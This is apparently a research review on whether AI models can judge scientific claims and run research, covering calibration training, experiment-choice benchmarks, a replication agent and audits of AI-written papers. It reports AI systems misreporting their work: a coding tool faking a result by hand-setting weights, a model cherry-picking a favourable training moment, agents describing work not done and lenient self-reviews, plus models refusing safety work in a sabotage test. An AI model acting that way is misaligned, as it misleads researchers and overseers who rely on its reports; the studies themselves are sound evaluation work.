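The reward-trained model without reasoning ranked hypotheses much better than Qwen3 had before training, but only slightly better than Claude Opus 5. Most of its lead over Claude came from better calibration. The large commercial models ranked the hypotheses fairly well but got worse Brier scores than a forecaster who always answers 50%, because their probabilities were too low.

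The low probabilities may have been reasonable, because only about 9% of measurements in the drug data show a significant effect. Igoe and colleagues, however, selected the hypotheses so that half would be true. Only the trained models could learn this 50% base rate, because they had seen thousands of examples. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

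Some test answers, including more than half of those in genetics, also appeared as evidence in training examples. Removing them changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so this leakage doesn't explain the gains.

### How far to move on new evidence

Because the models saw the evidence one result at a time, Igoe and colleagues could also measure how much each result changed a forecast. The change in a model's odds is in effect the likelihood ratio it assigns to the new result. They compared this change, on a logarithmic scale, with the change that the actual outcomes justified. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size, and a lower slope means the model overreacted.

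Untrained Qwen3 had a slope of 0.13. When it multiplied its odds by 10, the outcomes justified a factor of only 10^0.13, or about 1.3. The reward-trained model without reasoning had a slope of 0.89, close to the ideal of 1. The classifier had the best Brier score and AUC, but its slope was only 0.41. A model can therefore give good final forecasts and still badly misjudge individual pieces of evidence, which would matter to a reader who asks it how much weight a missing ablation deserves. Random variation in the models' answers makes the overreaction look somewhat larger than it is, except in the classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input.

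Good probabilities also helped choose the next experiment, but only when a program used them to calculate how much each option was likely to reveal. The first experiment chosen this way provided about 2.5 times as much information as the best one picked by a model asked to choose directly. When Igoe and colleagues asked the trained model to choose directly, it did no better than the other models.

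### Calibration carried over, ranking didn't

A model for triage will meet subjects on which it has no outcomes to learn from. To test this, Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two of their three fields and tested it on the one they had left out. They split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score ≈ reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is a calibration error that measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so it should be low. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate hypotheses that are often true from those that are rarely true, and should be high. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is 0.25 here. The last two columns show how much of the improvement from training on all three fields remained when the tested field was left out of training.

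| Field left out | Brier score, untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of drugs on genes | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants and traits | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

In the new field, the classifier kept most of its improvement in calibration but almost none of its improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. In two of the three fields, it did worse than answering 50% every time.

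Even the calibration result may be too optimistic. Half of the hypotheses were true in every field, so a classifier that had learned this base rate from two fields would look well calibrated in the third. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the transfer. They ran this test only on the classifier, so the models trained with the reward above might behave differently.

### Teaching triage with scored forecasts

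These results suggest that a model can learn how sure to be from a proper scoring rule, but needs outcomes from the field itself to learn which papers deserve confidence. A model trained on psychology replications might stop stating 95% and still be unable to rank machine-learning papers. SCORE's AI systems had a similar weakness.

Calibration is also easier to fix than ranking. Igoe and colleagues rescaled an untrained model's probabilities and came close to the calibration of their trained models. Rescaling requires some known outcomes but no retraining. It keeps the hypotheses in the same order, so it can't improve the ranking.

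EDB-Bio had 32,000 training examples per field, while the hybrid prediction markets had 402 replication outcomes to train on. The ICML contest produced thousands of verdicts, but an honest reward gives honest forecasts only of whatever the researchers score. Suppose a judge gets 20% of its verdicts wrong in either direction. A claim with a 90% chance of being true then has a

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

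chance of a "verified" label, and a model trained on these verdicts earns the most by stating 74%. It would be perfectly calibrated to the judge and too doubtful about the claim.

Any set of retests used for training should cover many subfields and vary in the share of claims that hold up, so that a model can't succeed by learning one base rate. Researchers should leave whole subfields out of training and, for those subfields, report resolution separately from calibration. A model could also be given the error-finders' list of possible faults alongside each paper and learn from the retests which faults predict failure. Researchers can't learn this from either the GPT-5 checker or the GitHub issues alone.

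## Research judgement in AI agents and in alignment work

A model that is good at spotting errors and predicting results can still be a poor researcher if it chooses uninformative experiments or misreads what they show. Two studies from October 2026 measured this side of research judgement in AI agents, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the best model used its experiments more efficiently than human experts. The other found no clear evidence that the idea an agent ranked first was a better choice than the one it had written down first.

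### A fixed problem with a score to improve

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated choosing experiments from programming them. The model under test describes an experiment in words. Another agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the score, and the model then decides what to try next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 AI chip, or after 120 hours in total. The eight problems include choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. They also recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, to direct the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

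They compared the two with

compute multiplier = experts' computing time / model's computing time,

where both times are what it took to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, so it needed about 43% of the experts' computing time. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because there are only eight problems and the multiplier varies enormously between them. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven problems it agreed to work on, with an interval that includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts.

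The comparison is fairly strict on the models because it sets their typical run against the best human attempt. It is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared recent models with Claude Opus 5 and converted the result using Opus 5's multiplier against the experts. The gain is mainly in speed. Since December 2025 the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, but their final scores relative to the experts have not accelerated in the same way.

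In the transcripts, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, a weakness that matters a lot for judging papers. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation.

The models also depended on having a good score to work with. On four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the validation data, and Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few problems. The experts had also worked with the scores, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with experts working without them.

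### Predicting the next score

A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments from their own runs. The model saw the problem, the description of the new experiment, and the earlier experiments in that run with their scores. Its error was

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores.

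If scores in a run had been moving by 2 points at a time and the model was off by 1 point, its error was 0.5.

| Forecast | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Leading models | about 0.41 |
| Perfect forecaster | at least 0.211 |

The last row is above zero because the same experiment gives different scores with different seeds. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this limit by running 24 experiments nine times each. They describe the models as halfway from the first row to the last, which is where the 0.41 comes from. The models have covered about 43% of the distance if it is measured from the better of the two simple rules. The true limit is probably higher than 0.211, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the coding agent might interpret a description, so the models may be closer to the limit than these figures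 suggest.

This is a real skill, but judging a new paper is harder because the reader usually sees only the experiments its authors chose to include, while the models had a series of earlier scores from the same project.

### Choosing among their own ideas

In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) let the agents decide what to investigate. Six models each read seven recent language-processing papers, once alone and once as a team of several copies. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for each, stated the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the five. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results without knowing who had proposed each experiment.

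The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The agents were less good at identifying these experiments than at writing them. An agent's first choice was the experiment the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But always picking the experiment the agent had written first would have done almost as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% interval −8 to 15). The two picks were the same in 47% of cases, so any advantage had to come from the other 53%, and seven papers are too few to rule out a useful advantage.

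The order in which an agent lists its experiments also carries some information, since it does better than chance. Perhaps the agent has done most of its choosing by the time it writes the list. Alternatively, agents may list obvious experiments first, and the judges, which are also language models, may prefer them. Kanke found evidence of both tendencies. No human rated anything in the study, so it can't show whether experienced researchers would have agreed with the judges.

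The forecasts were better than a base rate, with a Brier score of 0.192 against 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well, so the agent's own reading and searching did not measurably improve the forecasts.

Comparing these scores between models is risky because each model set its own tests. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 0.120, but only 20% of its experiments passed their thresholds, and forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.199 with a 48% pass rate, for which a constant forecast would have scored 0.25, so it beat its constant forecast by slightly more than Astra did. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251, worse than the 0.206 it would have scored by always forecasting its own pass rate.

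### Why both results can be right

An agent that can score its results reliably can make many bad choices and still succeed. Suppose one idea in five is good and the agent can't tell which. It succeeds 20% of the time if it has to commit to one idea, but about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if it can try ten and keep the best. TasteVal allows this kind of search, while Kanke's agents had to rank their ideas before seeing any results.

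That can't be the whole explanation, because the human experts in TasteVal saw the same scores. Opus 5.5 must be good at learning from one experiment what to try next. But it could still be mediocre at deciding which of five different questions deserves funding before it has any results.

The two studies also make different comparisons. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with people, while Kanke compared an agent's ranking with a simple rule. Human researchers might not improve on their own first idea either, but nobody has tested that on these papers.

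The studies roughly agree on originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions. In Kanke's study, 44% of the experiments appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that other models had written from the paper alone.

### Faraday, an agent trained on replications

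Perhaps an agent could learn judgement the way many doctoral students do, by redoing other people's experiments. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 such tasks built from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour and a seventh of a chip to reproduce that figure. The original experiment rarely fits within those limits, so the agent has to work out which parts of it are essential to the claim.

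They used 242 of the tasks to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that delegates the programming to OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the other 68 tasks, which came from scientific fields outside its training. Before training, the same model with the same coding tool was the weakest system in the comparison, so the training clearly had an effect.

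In one task, the figure was about a small network that learns to produce a regular rhythm, but at first the network failed to learn. Faraday's coding tool tried to set its weights by hand, which would have produced the right picture without testing anything. Faraday stopped the tool and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5, working alone, pushed the network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a favourable moment from its training.

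The 60% depends on a judge, another copy of GPT-5.5 with a scoring guide, which is the same arrangement that supplied the rewards in training. Falck and colleagues describe the judge as agreeing with human assessment. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The judge's τ with human experts was 0.19, meaning they ordered about 60% of pairs the same way. Two experts had a τ of only 0.30 with each other, or 65% of pairs. The tasks were deliberately difficult ones, on which the judge and a simpler version of it had disagreed most. Experts also preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 cases, but Falck and colleagues had chosen cases where the judge had already scored Faraday much higher. It is still unknown whether people would prefer Faraday's work on average.

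A more basic problem for triage is that the scoring guide rewards a replication for supporting the paper's claim and for resembling the original figure. An agent that correctly found a claim to be false could lose marks on both. Faraday may have learned to carry out a faithful test, which is valuable, but this reward doesn't teach it to doubt a paper. The training would be much closer to what a sceptical reader does if it included papers whose claims are known to have failed and rewarded the agent for showing that they fail.

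### Agents as judges of their own work

Agents have to judge their own results before anyone else does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' versions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

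The agents had received warnings that something was wrong. Each could send its draft to a separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. This reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, including hand-picked test cases and conclusions that went far beyond the experiments. But it listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools.

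Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer can judge research quality or just rejects everything. Kirgis and colleagues would have needed to include some good papers to calculate a likelihood ratio.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a different AI reviewer's decisions with ICLR's. This reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, accepted 76% of a sample of papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. With 32% of submissions accepted, approval raises a paper's chance of acceptance to about 41%. That is weak evidence, and it only predicts what a conference will accept.

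Zhang and colleagues also had agents write 117 papers. The reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave those by Claude Code an average of 5.45 out of 10, between ICLR's rejected papers (5.34) and its accepted ones (5.59). Scores dropped when reviewers could see the code and logs. Numbers in the paper didn't match the underlying results in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code.

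### 114 papers out of 135

The largest test of this kind is *Into the Unknown*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), a team led from Carnegie Mellon University. The team asked ten scientists, mostly in physics, chemistry and materials science, for unpublished ideas that would extend their own papers. Nine agents each wrote papers on the same 15 ideas. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the check, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

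*Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 58 of 64 self-assessments by the agents were too forgiving. The self-reviews that Kirgis and colleagues collected were harsh. This may have been because the reviewer was a separate copy that used a conference review form and had not worked on the draft, unlike an agent that has just spent hours on a project and has to decide whether it is finished.

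A paper failed the integrity check if it broke any one condition, so the pass rate makes the typical paper look worse than it is. If there were 20 conditions and a paper had an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it would pass only 36% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the model with the best record, was also the grader.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked both concerns by having a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. The second model ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so Astra's lead probably isn't just favouritism. But it passed twice as many papers, so the 114 partly reflects how strict the original grader was.

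They also labelled 256 numerical claims by hand to see what was wrong with the unsupported ones. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A checker that only searched the files for the number would have passed 87% to 95% of these misattributed figures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the surrounding text fits the source. It was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were fine, so a missing certificate is no reason to disbelieve a number.

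A correctly sourced number can still mislead. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing, if at all. After Owen removed it, little of the claimed improvement remained. To catch the problem, a reader of the write-up would have needed to ask how many runs the agents had done.

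### Trials on alignment research

Only a few trials have so far tested AI agents directly on alignment research, and the work is easier to score in some than in others. Kirgis and colleagues list one on weak-to-strong training, which uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Agents worked in parallel to improve the method, and the developers reported that the agents beat a limited human comparison. Much like the problems in TasteVal, this one has a numerical score to improve.

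One of the two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues was also alignment research. It addressed a question from the UK AI Security Institute about how to describe and control the personas a language model can adopt. The agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When it later gave a rival method the same training budget, the result overturned its main claim. The agent deserves credit for running that control and reporting the outcome, but it should have made the comparison much earlier.

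Kirgis and colleagues considered one of the agent's results potentially interesting. Training a model only on the style of misaligned answers didn't cause emergent misalignment. The agent's own reviewer seems to have meant the same result when it called a finding "close to definitional", since nobody should expect a harmless tone to cause harmful actions. Both readings are reasonable, and rerunning the experiment couldn't settle which is right, because they disagree about what the result means.

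*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge alignment proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the final test, models had to say which proposal in each of 92 pairs the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the others were close to chance. A human researcher would be right on an estimated 77%.

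With so few pairs, the 60% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. If anything, the comparison favoured the models, because they saw both proposals side by side, whereas the 77% comes from scores that different people may have given to each proposal separately. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the set-up gave enough resources for a considered opinion.

The study's most important finding is that researchers' preferences between proposals agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among strongly held preferences. It reached 77% only when Baig and colleagues kept pairs at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The benchmark therefore consists of the easier cases. For an ordinary pair of proposals, there may be no stable expert opinion for a model to learn.

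### Cheap tests, and what they leave unsettled

The best argument for teaching triage on alignment papers is that many of their claims are cheap to test. Researchers can often fine-tune a small open model, add a control and get an answer the same day. In Kanke's study, an agent working alone could propose, run and rerun an experiment for about $3. Of the experiments, 24% tested a claim from the original paper. At that price, 32,000 outcomes, as many as Igoe and colleagues had for each field of biology, would cost about $100,000. The papers in Kanke's study were about language processing in general, but much of alignment research uses the same models and methods.

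Readers can check some claims without running an experiment. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noticed that a figure listed Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorized a paper that came out that December. A model trained to compare dates could have caught this in seconds.

However, the $3 price applies only to experiments that take at most 45 minutes on one chip, and their results can be hard to interpret. Four of Kanke's agents tested whether a model's own errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. The reviewing models read all four results as support for the idea. Three agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, and the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. A forecaster trained on pass or fail would have learned that the same idea was right three times and wrong once. The soundness labels also partly reflected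 which model had run the experiment. The judges rejected 18% of Claude Opus 5.5's experiments and 3% of GPT-6.1 Sol's.

The most important claims in alignment have the fewest settled outcomes, and scored forecasts can't teach a model about claims that are never scored. Many laboratories have reproduced emergent misalignment, but they still disagree about its cause. No experiment on today's models can fully answer whether a training method will keep a much more capable future model honest.

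The 53% agreement shows that expert approval, the obvious substitute, would be a poor one. A model trained on such preferences would learn the raters' tastes, including any mistakes they share. Citations have a similar problem. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would collect citations, which they did badly, but its developers suspect that citation speed is itself a flawed measure of good research. Approval is still useful for deciding what to read, but it shouldn't be used to label results as true when training a model.

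### An assistant with convenient preferences

An AI assistant might also be less critical of results that suit it or its developer, such as a paper concluding that models like itself are safe. There is little direct evidence of this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They confirmed no cases, although two models from the Claude 4.5 generation often refused to engage with the work. Newer models could behave differently.

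Ordinary leniency is better documented. The Carnegie Mellon agents were too forgiving of their own papers, and *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), cited by Kanke, found that models lean strongly towards approval when asked whether research proposals are sound. But Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents gave up attractive claims when the data went against them. A general habit of approval would be harmful in a field where many papers report that a safety method works, even without a preference for one kind of conclusion, which none of these findings shows.

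An average score could hide such a preference. Suppose an assistant reviews 100 unsound papers, 50 with reassuring conclusions and 50 with alarming ones. If it finds the fault in 40 of the alarming papers and 25 of the reassuring ones, it catches 65% overall, the same as an even-handed assistant that catches 65% of each kind. But the biased assistant misses the fault in 25 reassuring papers and only 10 alarming ones.

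Researchers could test whether an AI assistant scrutinises reassuring and alarming results equally. They would write up the same experiment twice, once with a reassuring result and once with an alarming one, plant the same fault in both papers, and compare how often the assistant finds it. Because they know where the fault is, they don't need expert opinion or a settled answer about future models to score the test.
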